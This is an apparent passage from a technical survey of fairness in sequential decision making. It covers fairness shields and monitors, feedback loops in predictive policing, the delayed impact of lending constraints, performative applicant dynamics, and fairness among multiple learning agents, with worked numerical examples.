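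A larger state means more situations to learn about, so the FairQCM algorithm also learns from altered versions of each experience, in which the memory holds different totals. When a shop gives a doughnut to a customer who has already had four, the algorithm also calculates what the reward would have been if that customer had had none, or seven. It can do this because the totals affect the reward but not who comes to the counter. In a simulated shop with five customers and 100 doughnuts, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than programs that learned only from real experience. It also did best in a lending simulation, where every method reached the bank's 10% profit target. That test compared the number of loans to each group rather than the rate. Comparing numbers makes sense only for groups of similar size.

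Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that a program should gradually forget. They replace each user's total with

Z_t = γₚ Z_(t−1) + u_t

where u_t is what the user receives at step t and γₚ is a discount factor for the past. If u_t is at most 1, Z can never exceed 1 / (1 − γₚ). With γₚ = 0.99 the limit is 100, and a benefit loses half its weight after 69 steps. Over 10,000 steps, ten users' full totals, rounded to whole numbers, can take about 10⁴⁰ combinations of values, compared with about 10²⁰ for the discounted ones.

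Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is the only user for ten steps before Bob joins. If there is one item per step and the program maximises the smaller total, full memory gives Bob the next ten items. With γₚ = 0.9, Bob gets five before Alice gets another. That seems reasonable if Bob was absent, but much less so if someone had kept him out, because an institution could then wait for its own discrimination to fade from the record. Kumar and Yeoh say that full memory suits health care and education funding, where past disparities matter.

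In their experiment, a program divided two items per step among ten users, two of whom usually had the highest need. With undiscounted totals, it learned fair policies in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a program without memory. Programs with discounted totals learned fair policies at every run length. The best discount factor depended on the welfare function. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but 0.99 was needed to maximise the minimum.

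Forgetting may not be the only solution. One of the programs that Alamdari and colleagues tested subtracts the smallest total from every total, which preserves the differences between them and keeps the numbers small as long as the allocation stays fairly even. Kumar and Yeoh compared full totals, discounted totals and no memory, but not this method.

### Monitors and shields

A policy that was fair in training may be unfair in use if the model of the world was wrong or the world has changed. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that updates an estimate of a running system's bias after every event, with an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. The monitor doesn't need access to the system's code or policy, so an outside watchdog could run it.

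One of their examples is the gap in average credit score between two groups of borrowers. This gap is difficult to estimate because each loan changes the scores being measured. The monitor therefore needs a rule that gives the effect of each event. For example, if a repayment raises a borrower's score by 1 point, it raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor can use this rule to correct earlier observations for later events, and then combine them with new ones. Henzinger and colleagues report tight estimates on simulated lending and on the allocation of inspectors to sites. However, the method depends on the rule being accurate. If refusals also lower people's scores and the rule leaves this out, the estimate will drift away from the true gap.

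A monitor only gives a warning. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) adds a program, called a shield, that can overrule the one recommending decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives their group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. The gap between groups must be at or below a limit κ after a fixed number of decisions, and the shield tries to achieve this at the lowest expected cost.

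The shield works backwards from the end. A finished history h has a cost v(h) of 0 if its gap is within the limit and infinity if it is not. For an unfinished history,

v(h) = Σ Pr(x) min{v(h, follow), v(h, overrule) + c}

where the sum covers every possible next applicant and recommendation x, and c is the cost of overruling. The shield takes the cheaper option each time and never one with infinite cost. For demographic parity, only four numbers in the history matter, namely how many people from each group have applied and how many the firm has accepted. This keeps the calculation manageable, at about one second for 100 decisions. The probabilities can be wrong without weakening the guarantee, since they affect only the cost.

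Suppose κ is 0.05 and one decision remains out of 20. The firm has hired 5 of 10 men and 4 of 9 women. If the last applicant is a woman, the shield must make the firm hire her, because rejecting her would leave hiring rates of 50% for men and 40% for women. If the last applicant is a man, the shield must make the firm reject him. The applicant's ability makes no difference, so the guarantee for groups can make the treatment of individuals arbitrary near the deadline.

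Cano and colleagues tested shields on programs trained with four standard datasets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, the programs broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but with one they never did. At a limit of 0.1, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9% on every dataset. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced it far more, by over 50% for gender in the German credit data. This is probably because information about who was qualified reaches the shield only after each decision, so it has to guard against the worst case. A real firm would not have that information about the people it rejected, even after the decision.

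Repeating the same shield every period can reproduce the result of the two-year example. With periods of 50 decisions, suppose the firm first sees 1 applicant from A and 49 from B and rejects them all, then sees 49 from A and 1 from B and accepts them all. The firm accepts both groups at the same rate within each period, but overall it accepts 98% of A and 2% of B. Cano and colleagues suggest keeping both groups' rates within the same narrow band in every period, such as 40% to 50%, which guarantees that the combined rates stay in the band too. That band would have ruled out a year at 80% followed by a year at 0%. They also suggest computing a new shield for each period that takes the whole history into account.

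| Shield over ten periods | Runs within the limit, demographic parity | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Same shield each period | 96% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 83% | 56% |
| New shield each period | 100% | 100% |

The fixed band did worst because it needs enough applicants from both groups. With only two applicants from a group, the possible rates are 0%, 50% and 100%, all of which may fall outside the band. When a period had too few applicants for the guarantee to hold, the shield did not intervene.

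### Letting stakeholders see the trade-offs

The methods so far require a designer to pick one notion of fairness and a limit or penalty before training. Cimpean and colleagues designed FAReL for people who cannot say in advance how much performance they would give up. Its reward is a vector with up to eight components: performance, five group notions of fairness and two individual ones. A single network learns many policies at once. It takes the current state, the number of steps left and the user's target for each component, and outputs an action aimed at those targets. Stakeholders can then look at the results the policies achieved and choose among them.

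In the hiring scenario, the program must build a team of 100 from up to 1,000 applicants. In the second scenario, a credit card company checks up to 1,000 transactions in a week for fraud and should treat customers from two continents fairly. Each experiment used ten training runs of 500,000 steps.

In hiring, a program that optimised only performance came close to the best possible score on all the notions of group fairness. It did worse on both individual notions, which also conflicted with each other. One compares the hiring probabilities of every pair of applicants, while the other compares the decision on each applicant with the decisions on the five most similar people. When Cimpean and colleagues optimised for performance, one group notion and one individual notion together, group fairness stayed high and performance fell slightly.

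In fraud detection, policies with almost the same performance differed widely on equal opportunity and on predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged transactions be fraudulent on each continent. Group fairness also improved over longer windows, probably because the program had more time to correct earlier imbalances. In hiring, the length of the window had little effect on group fairness.

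Cimpean and colleagues also added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for hiring men, or for hiring Belgian men. Programs that optimised demographic parity and individual fairness alongside this biased reward still scored well on the group fairness notions. This result is encouraging, but it depends on a simulator that reveals every applicant's true quality. The experiments also do not test whether stakeholders would choose well from a large set of policies.

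### When group criteria conflict

The contrast between hiring and fraud has a mathematical explanation. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 60 of 100 women are suitable, and a firm satisfies equalized odds by hiring 80% of the suitable and 20% of the unsuitable people in each group. It hires 100 men, of whom 80 are suitable, and 56 women, of whom 48 are suitable. Demographic parity fails because the firm hires 50% of the men and 56% of the women. Predictive parity fails because 80% of the men hired are suitable, compared with 86% of the women hired. When the groups differ in the share who are suitable, a firm can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only if it hires no unsuitable people or no suitable ones.

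Return parity can also conflict with these criteria. Chi and colleagues leave open whether it is compatible with demographic parity, but the two can conflict. If a loan is worth 2 to each member of one group and 1 to each member of the other, equal returns require the bank to lend to the second group twice as often, while demographic parity requires it to lend to both at the same rate.

Few applications need exact equality on every fairness criterion. A designer can decide which error does more harm to the people affected, set a strict limit on the criterion that measures it and looser limits on the rest, and use a tool like FAReL to see which limits a program can meet. The conflict between criteria also shrinks as the program becomes more accurate or the groups become more alike. The program's decisions can make groups more or less alike, but a test at a single moment does not measure that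 change.

### People who belong to several groups

Cimpean and colleagues tested a population in which 40% were Belgian men, 40% Belgian women, 15% foreign men and 5% foreign women. Suppose a firm hired from such a population at the following rates.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| Foreign | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A firm can satisfy demographic parity exactly for gender and for nationality and still hire no foreign women. To address this, Cimpean and colleagues combine group fairness with individual fairness, comparing candidates with a distance measure that leaves out gender and nationality. A foreign woman and a Belgian woman with the same qualifications should then have the same chance of being hired. In their tests, individual fairness remained good when foreign women became a small minority.

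That result is weaker than it looks, because the measure averages over all pairs of applicants. Only 9.5% of pairs consist of one foreign woman and one other person, so even excluding every foreign woman has a limited effect on the score. Setting a limit for the worst-treated pair, or directly checking each subgroup that is large enough to measure, would be safer.

A subgroup's hiring rate can be measured reliably only if the window includes enough of its members. A window of 100 applicants contains about five foreign women, and if their true hiring rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants there are about 50, and the typical error falls to 7 points. Longer windows therefore measure small subgroups more accurately, but they take longer to reveal a problem. A firm could use a short window for large groups and a long one for small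 groups. FAReL could accommodate this, since Cimpean and colleagues note that each fairness notion could have its own window.

### When group labels are missing

The benefit rate, the linear program, the monitor and the shield all require knowing each person's group, so a firm without group labels cannot use them.

Individual fairness needs no group labels if it measures how similar people are only by their qualifications. Another option is to protect every possible group at once. Chi and colleagues point to a 2018 method by Tatsunori Hashimoto and co-authors that minimises the worst average error any group could have, without using group labels. This helps protect minorities from being badly served, but it cannot enforce equal rates between two particular groups, and the worst-served people may simply be those whose cases are hardest to predict.

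Where the law allows an outside body to hold the group labels, the best solution may be for that body to run the shield while the firm keeps the applications. The shield needs only a person's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it, so the outside body would not need to see the applications and the firm would not be told anyone's ethnicity. The firm would still see which of its decisions the shield had overruled, though, and with enough of these it might be able to guess applicants' ethnicity.

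## Why fairness guarantees fail when the environment responds to decisions

A firm with complete group labels can still find that a fairness guarantee does not hold, because the proof describes a model of its applicants and the real applicants may behave differently. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee holds for a stated environment, a stated outcome and known groups.
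2. In use, a program's decisions change the people it decides about.
3. The program learns the outcomes only of the people it selects.
4. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the program.
5. A policy that is provably fair in the model can therefore be unfair in use.

It follows only that a fairness guarantee can fail. How badly it fails depends on how strongly people respond to decisions and how much the program can observe.

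### What a guarantee assumes

Wen and colleagues' linear program finds a policy with equal loan rates if the bank supplies the correct transition probabilities. Small errors in these probabilities compound over time. Suppose the bank assumes that 90% of rejected women apply again each year, but only 70% do. After five years of rejections, its model predicts that 59% still apply, when the actual figure is 17%.

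Researchers' own tests often cannot expose such errors. For example, *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) evaluates each trained policy in a separate environment with the same dynamics as the training environment.

A model can also leave out a possible action. Nashed and colleagues describe a power company whose model divides a region into too few neighbourhoods. When supply runs short, the program can only cut off large areas, so some people lose power unnecessarily. This would happen even if the program were proven to share the cuts evenly between those areas.

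Some guarantees, such as those of the loan lottery and the shield of Cano and colleagues, hold even if the model of the applicants is wrong. But these methods control only the decisions, so they guarantee nothing about whether borrowers end up better off.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how the police software described earlier behaves in a model city with two districts and one officer. They represent the crime records as an urn, with a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day has three steps:

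1. The software draws a ball at random and sends the officer to that district.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. The software puts the ball back and, if the officer found a crime, adds another of the same colour.

The district without a patrol adds nothing to the records that day, whatever happens there.

If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols in each district is random. Starting from one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the share going to the district with more crime tends to 100%, even for rates of 10% and 11%, where patrols in proportion to crime would be split 48/52. The two piles of balls grow like savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest, and the second account eventually holds almost all the money.

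The shift in patrols toward the busier district can be very slow, however. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, the busier district reaches 60% of patrols on the average path only after about 14,000 more crimes are recorded, which would take one officer about 370 years.

A simulation of Oakland, California, by Ensign and colleagues is better evidence of a practical problem. It used estimates of 3.69 drug incidents a day in one area and 2.82 in another. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, to imitate how real software gives recent crimes more weight. Assigning patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 57% of officers to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days the software was sending nearly all of them there.

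The problem shrinks when evidence also comes from elsewhere. Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If those reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the model without forgetting settles at a share x of patrols in the first area, where

x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

The solution is about 60%, close to the correct 57%. Real reports are less reliable because people report some crimes more than others and report crime more often in some areas. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, Ensign and colleagues still found signs of runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

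Their correction discards some of the officer's discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software keeps 10% of the crimes the officer finds there and 90% of those in B. With true rates λ_A and λ_B, the expected numbers of new records per day are

0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 for B

so the records grow in proportion to the true rates. A police force can filter the data this way without altering the software. In the simulations, the urn settled at the correct shares and PredPol's patrols fluctuated around them.

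The correction removes the bias from selective observation, but it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. It also needs some patrols in every district. A firm could reweight its hiring records in a similar way, but it would have no records to reweight for a group it never hires from.

### When a loan helps or harms the borrower

Lending shows how decisions can change people as well as records. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine how a group's average credit score changes after one round of loans. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying and loses 150 for defaulting. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

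Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. A bank that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even at ρ = 0.8. A loan to someone between these two values costs the bank money but raises the borrower's expected score. Below two thirds, the loan harms both.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 20 repay with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.5, and the bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

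| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3.0 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. Demographic parity can improve the group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on the loan rate the two groups share. If the other group is much larger and the bank would lend to 80% of it, the shared rate will be close to 80% and the smaller group's average score will fall. Any rate above 44% leaves the smaller group worse off than if the bank had maximised profit.

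Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans or reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose group A, the disadvantaged group, and group B have 100 people each. In A, 30 people repay with probability 0.9 and 70 with probability 0.1. In B, 50 repay with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.7. The most profitable policy lends to 30 people in A and 50 in B, which covers 79% of the expected repayers in A but only 56% of those in B. The lender loses the least profit in equalising these rates by cutting A's loans from 30 to about 21.

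Liu and colleagues tested the policies on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity did not, and it affected their scores similarly to maximising profit. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the policies lowered the average.

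The proof that maximising profit never lowers a group's average score assumes that every loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This assumption could fail for a lender that earns money from penalty fees. The model also measures the effect of a loan only by credit score, so it leaves out the benefit of whatever the borrower bought with the money. Fairness constraints do better if the bank underestimates how often a group repays, because without them the bank would lend that group too little.

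Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the bank loses. In the example with three kinds of borrower, the bank would lend to 40% of the group if it could afford to. This method doesn't rely on equal rates to produce good outcomes, but the bank has to predict accurately how a loan will affect each borrower.

### One constraint with opposite effects

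Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow groups over many rounds. Let α be the share of a group that is qualified now. The share in the next round is

α′ = (1 − α)g₀ + αg₁

where g₀ is the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified and g₁ is the probability that a qualified person stays qualified. Both depend on whom the institution accepts. Acceptance may give people resources and confidence, which the researchers call the "leg-up" effect, or it may reduce their motivation to stay qualified.

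A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an institution accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a fairness rule changes both rates to 50%. A person's chance of being qualified next year depends only on their group and the decision. If acceptance helps, accepted people have an 80% chance in A and 60% in B, while rejected people have a 60% chance in A and 40% in B. If acceptance reduces motivation, accepted people have a 60% chance in A and 40% in B, while rejected people have an 80% chance in A and 60% in B.

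| Effect of acceptance | Qualified before the rule, A / B | Qualified after the rule, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 72% / 48% | 70% / 50% |
| Reduces motivation | 68% / 52% | 70% / 50% |

The rule narrows the gap from 24 points to 20 in the first case and widens it from 16 to 20 in the second. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for demographic parity and equal opportunity when equally qualified people in the two groups have the same distribution of scores but respond differently to decisions. They also show that if two groups would become equally qualified without a constraint but their scores are distributed differently, either constraint makes them unequally qualified.

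These theorems assume that the institution maximises its immediate reward in each round and that the population has a single equilibrium. A program that plans ahead might avoid some of the harm. Some populations never settle into an equilibrium. In simulations based on American reoffending data, reoffending rates oscillated in 29% of the settings in which imprisonment made people less likely to reoffend.

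Zhang and colleagues also used the 2003 credit scores, in simulations where getting a loan made people more likely to repay later. Demographic parity generally brought black and white borrowers' repayment rates closer together, whereas Liu and colleagues found it could lower black borrowers' scores. The two studies measure different outcomes and make different assumptions about how a loan affects a borrower. The credit data cannot show which assumption is right because they do not follow the same people after different decisions.

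Zhang and colleagues prove that, under either response, increasing people's chances of becoming or staying qualified after any decision raises the group's eventual qualification rate. An institution could therefore offer training to the people it rejects, or support to those it accepts, without first finding out which effect is stronger.

### Applicants who stop applying

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2020 for using simulations to study the long-term effects of decisions. They tested simple models of bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention, and found that analysing a single step can give an incomplete picture of those effects. They released their software as Google's *ML-fairness-gym*. Palit, Das and colleagues recount in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) that enforcing equal opportunity at every step of the lending simulation harmed the disadvantaged group over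 time, but maximising profit did not.

D'Amour and colleagues kept the pool of loan applicants fixed, but Palit and colleagues let it change in response to the bank's decisions. In their simulator, 12,000 men and 12,000 women decide whether to apply for loans. Members of a wealthier group apply more often, each approval encourages more applications from the applicant's group, and men start out wealthier. The transition probabilities therefore depend on the bank's policy, and the researchers call this kind of problem a performative MDP. The bank cannot solve it by including people's willingness to apply in the state, because the bank cannot observe that willingness, and a group that stops applying produces no data.

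They trained programs that took these responses into account, using different penalties for unfairness. The last column of the table divides the growth in men's average wealth by the growth in women's.

| Bank's objective | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's growth / women's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
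| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The program with the equal opportunity penalty soon approved suitable men and women at almost the same rate, so the penalty then had little effect and the program went back to maximising profit. Men made four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8% as women stopped applying.

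Penalising unequal wealth closed the gap but cut profit by about a third. However, borrowers in this simulator lose nothing when they default, so the bank can't harm them by lending them too much, which is the harm Liu and colleagues found. The experiment is good evidence that equal approval rates can hide a shrinking pool of applicants, but weaker evidence that a real bank should adopt the wealth penalty.

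People might also give up for other reasons. In a simulation by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues (*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*), applicants drop out after repeated unjust rejections or after seeing how the bank treats their peers. To choose a remedy, a bank would need to know which of these causes matters.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations whose designers chose how people respond. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating long-term fairness, takes its settings from earlier studies of lending, policing and opioid risk scores. It still describes its results as a what-if analysis, because they are only as good as the model of the environment.

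### Changes from outside

A guarantee can also fail because of events the program did not cause. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank accepts 80 of them in each group. A factory then closes, and 40 of the accepted borrowers in one group can no longer repay. That group now has 60 people who would repay, and the bank accepted 40 of them, so the acceptance rate among people who would repay falls to 67% in that group and stays at 80% in the other. The bank cannot measure this change because it sees only the defaults.

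Such changes are a form of distribution shift. Gohar and colleagues note that performative effects are another form, in which the program itself causes the shift. The remedy depends on the cause. A bank can change its lending policy to prevent a shift that the policy would cause, but it cannot prevent a recession that way.

Outside changes may also have larger effects than feedback does. Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to one round partly because economic conditions might outweigh the effects of lending over longer periods. If so, simulations that run for many rounds with a fixed economy exaggerate how much the policy matters.

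A program can adapt to outside changes by giving more weight to recent data, and a monitor like the one Henzinger and colleagues designed can give a warning. But relying less on old data can make feedback worse. In the policing model, discarding old records speeds up the runaway process because recent patrols then account for more of the remaining records.

Equality can also break down by chance. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) analyses groups that have equal advantages and are equal on average in the long run. Random events still open occasional, temporary gaps between them. If network effects give one group even a slight advantage, the gap can become permanent. A firm that reaches demographic parity therefore has to keep checking for it.

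### Learning how the environment responds

Several methods don't assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. The program learns them, with proven limits on both its regret and its total fairness violation, meaning how far it breaks the fairness condition over all rounds. Tongxin Yin and colleagues proved such limits in 2023. As Gohar and colleagues explain, this work keeps the total violation small instead of equalising the groups' long-term rewards.

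*Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2023) gives both kinds of limit for restless bandits, in which each arm has a state that can change even when the arm is not chosen. For example, a clinic may be able to phone only a few patients a day, while the health of the others also changes. If the clinic guarantees a patient an average of η calls a day, the patient should receive at least Hη calls over H days, and the violation is any shortfall.

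A limit on the total violation does not protect everyone equally. If the total grows as the square root of the number of episodes, the average violation per episode after 10,000 episodes is a tenth of the average after 100. This is another case of the cold start problem, because people in the early episodes face larger violations on average.

Wen and colleagues' plan avoids this by starting with a cautious policy and staying within its fairness tolerance during learning. The later version of their work, *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), proves that the plan's regret over N episodes grows no faster than N^(2/3). But this regret is measured against the best policy with only a quarter of the tolerance. Compared with the best policy that uses the full tolerance, a bank may lose more profit than the regret indicates.

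All these methods still assume that the transition probabilities are fixed, though unknown, and that the program can measure the relevant outcomes. The proofs also assume that time is divided into episodes that each start afresh. A bank cannot reset its borrowers between episodes as a simulation can, because the defaults it caused while learning remain.

Other researchers aim for a fair long-run state. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) computes lending policies that lead to a fair equilibrium. In its experiments, the groups' loan rates ended up close together but differed widely during the first 20 steps. Hu and colleagues therefore treat short-term and long-term fairness as separate requirements. Their program adjusts its decisions to keep them fair in each period and learns to bring the two groups' distributions of features, such as credit scores, closer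 together. Their method doesn't assume that fair decisions will produce a fair population, but it still relies on an accurate simulation of how people respond.

### Separating the environment's bias from the policy's

If women end up with lower returns than men, the cause may be the program's decisions, earlier disadvantages, or an environment that rewards women less for the same work. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses causal inference to separate these causes. It defines dynamics fairness as the absence of any direct effect of group membership on the reward or the next state. Two people in the same state who receive the same decision should then have the same prospects, whatever their group.

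Suppose men earn 50 on average and women 38, and that women would earn 44 if they kept their current qualifications and jobs but the market paid them as it pays men. The direct effect is 44 − 38 = 6, and the other 6 points of the gap come from differences in qualifications and decisions. Deng and colleagues prove that the gap in total return is the discounted sum of the gaps at each step, and they derive formulas for estimating the direct effects from data.

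If the environment is unfair, treating both groups identically will generally leave their returns unequal, so the program must favour the disadvantaged group to make them equal. If the environment is fair, Deng and colleagues recommend minimising differences in treatment. A non-zero direct effect shows that the environment is unfair, but a zero effect does not show that it is fair, because advantages for some members of a group can cancel out disadvantages for others.

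This approach drops the assumption that the environment treats groups alike, but it still requires group labels and a correct causal model. If the state omits something that affects pay, such as working hours, the program may wrongly attribute its effect to group membership.

Jitao Wang and colleagues applied a related idea, counterfactual fairness, to health care in 2025. A policy is counterfactually fair if a patient would have had the same chance of each treatment had they belonged to another group. Deleting ethnicity from the records is not enough, because the patient's medical history might also have been different. This approach does not assume that a patient's recorded state is a neutral basis for decisions, but it needs a causal model to estimate what the other history would have been. It also equalises only access to treatment, so patients can still have unequal health if the environment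 violates dynamics fairness.

### Uncertainty that falls unequally on groups

A bank usually knows less about groups it has rarely served. Suppose 280 of 400 past borrowers from one group repaid, and 7 of 10 from another. Both repayment rates are 70%, but the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 66% and 42%. A cautious bank that lends only when the lower end is above 60% will accept the first group and reject the second. Like the firm that stopped hiring women after three trials, the bank then never collects the evidence it lacks.

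*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) proposes exploring in proportion to uncertainty. For example, a bank would be more likely to make a loan when its prediction is less certain. The paper distinguishes this from affirmative action because the adjustment depends on how much the bank knows, not on group membership. In the paper's simulations, even simple exploration of this kind could improve measures of fairness without a fairness constraint or a reduction in the bank's expected reward.

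This method addresses the lack of outcome data for people the bank would otherwise reject. But it does not model how loans change borrowers, and the bank's old data can become misleading if the economy shifts. Exploration can also give two identical applicants different decisions, which Lee and colleagues warn may be unjustifiable or illegal in areas such as employment, criminal justice and essential financial services.

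Borrowers also bear some of the risk. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, an exploratory loan to someone who repays with probability 0.5 lowers that person's expected score by 37.5 points, even though the bank learns from it. A bank could reduce this harm by keeping exploratory loans small or by not reporting defaults on them.

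## Fairness among several learning agents

When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. The designer also has to decide whether the system should be fair to the agents themselves, the users they serve, or demographic groups within either.

### Who has a claim to fairness

Suppose three robots make 60 deliveries a day in a town with two districts.

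| Plan | Deliveries by each robot | Average wait, north / south |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20 | 10 / 40 minutes |
| B | 60, 0, 0 | 25 / 25 minutes |

Plan A shares the work evenly among the robots but serves the south badly. Plan B treats the districts alike but leaves two robots idle. Even if waits are equal across the districts, wheelchair users in both could still wait longer than other people.

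*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) treats leaving a robot idle as unfair because it wastes capacity, gives the other robots more work and lowers service quality. These reasons concern efficiency and customers rather than the idle robot's own interests. If each robot belonged to a contractor who earned a fee per delivery, the owner of an idle robot would also have a claim to fair treatment. Fairness between agents therefore matters most when each agent represents a person or an organisation.

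### Two measures of evenness

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the agents' rewards and x̄ their average. Two common measures are

coefficient of variation = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)) / x̄

Jain's index = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²)

For rewards of 6, 4 and 2, the average is 4 and the squared differences from it add up to 8. The coefficient of variation is √(8/2) / 4 = 0.5, and Jain's index is 12² / (3 × 56) = 0.86.

| Rewards | Coefficient of variation | Jain's index |
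|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a fixed number of agents, the two measures always rank results in the same order. If no reward is negative, Jain's index for n agents cannot fall below 1/n, which is about 0.33 for three agents.

Both measures ignore the size of the rewards, so a team can get a perfect score while earning almost nothing. They also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to each reward in the second row raises Jain's index from 0.86 to 0.99, although the gaps between the agents stay the same.

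### Planning for the worst-off agent

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, use a welfare function that avoids the problem of equally poor results. Their regularised max-min objective is

V(π) = min Jᵢ(π) + (ε/n) Σ Jᵢ(π)

where Jᵢ is agent i's expected return and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.1, returns of (5, 5) and (9, 5), which tie under the minimum alone, score 5.5 and 5.7. Zhang and Shah prove that the best policy under this objective is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy gives one agent more without giving another less.

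One way to find this policy is a linear program over action frequencies, like the one described earlier for welfare functions. But the program needs a constraint for every joint state, and ten machines with five possible conditions each have almost ten million joint states. A faster method treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the agent whose return counts:

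1. Start with a few policies and a few agents, and find the equilibrium of this small game. It gives a probability to each policy and each agent.
2. Use the agents' probabilities, plus a small equal amount for each agent, as weights on their rewards. Find the policy that maximises the weighted sum, which is an ordinary MDP.
3. Find the agent that does worst under the current mixture of policies.
4. Add the new policy or agent to the game if it would change the result, and repeat until neither does.

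Both methods require a central planner that knows the transition probabilities and every agent's rewards. The planner may also have to coordinate the agents while they act. Suppose two robots want to use one doorway, and the fair policy is to toss a coin to decide which goes. If each robot tosses its own coin instead, both will enter a quarter of the time, and neither will enter another quarter of the time. Zhang and Shah show that the agents can act separately without loss if the fair joint policy involves no chance.

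### Learning to share without a central planner

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN) for agents that learn separately. Let uᵢ be agent i's average reward so far, and ū the average of this figure over all agents. Each agent tries to maximise

(ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction rises when the team uses its resources well. The bottom rises when the agent is either above or below average.

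Suppose c = 1, ε = 0.1 and three agents have average rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their fair-efficient rewards are then 0.33, 2 and 0.33. If the first agent gives up 0.1 to the third, all three have a fair-efficient reward of 2. If all three averages fall to 0.02, each fair-efficient reward is 0.2, so the agents cannot earn a high one by doing nothing.

A single policy has difficulty learning both when to take a resource and when to leave it, so each agent has a controller and several sub-policies. One sub-policy maximises the agent's own reward. The others learn behaviours that the controller can tell apart, possibly including moving out of the way. The controller picks a sub-policy every T steps and learns how to choose from the fair-efficient reward.

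The agents can find ū without a central computer. Each takes its own average as its first estimate, then repeatedly moves that estimate towards its neighbours' estimates. For example, if three agents in a line have averages of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their estimates are about 0.27, 0.2 and 0.13 after one exchange, and all three approach 0.2 with further exchanges.

Jiang and Lu tested FEN on a five-by-five grid where four agents wanted to occupy the same square. When each agent maximised its own reward, one held the square 88% of the time and another never got it. Of the methods compared, FEN produced the most even division of time on the square and the highest minimum share, and the agents together used the square only slightly less.

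Jiang and Lu also prove that the optimal policies for the fair-efficient reward are Pareto efficient and give all agents equal amounts of the resource. The proof assumes that the agents can divide the resource in any proportion over an unlimited time. If one agent could never reach the resource, equality would require the others to leave it unused. The proof does not guarantee that training will find these policies.

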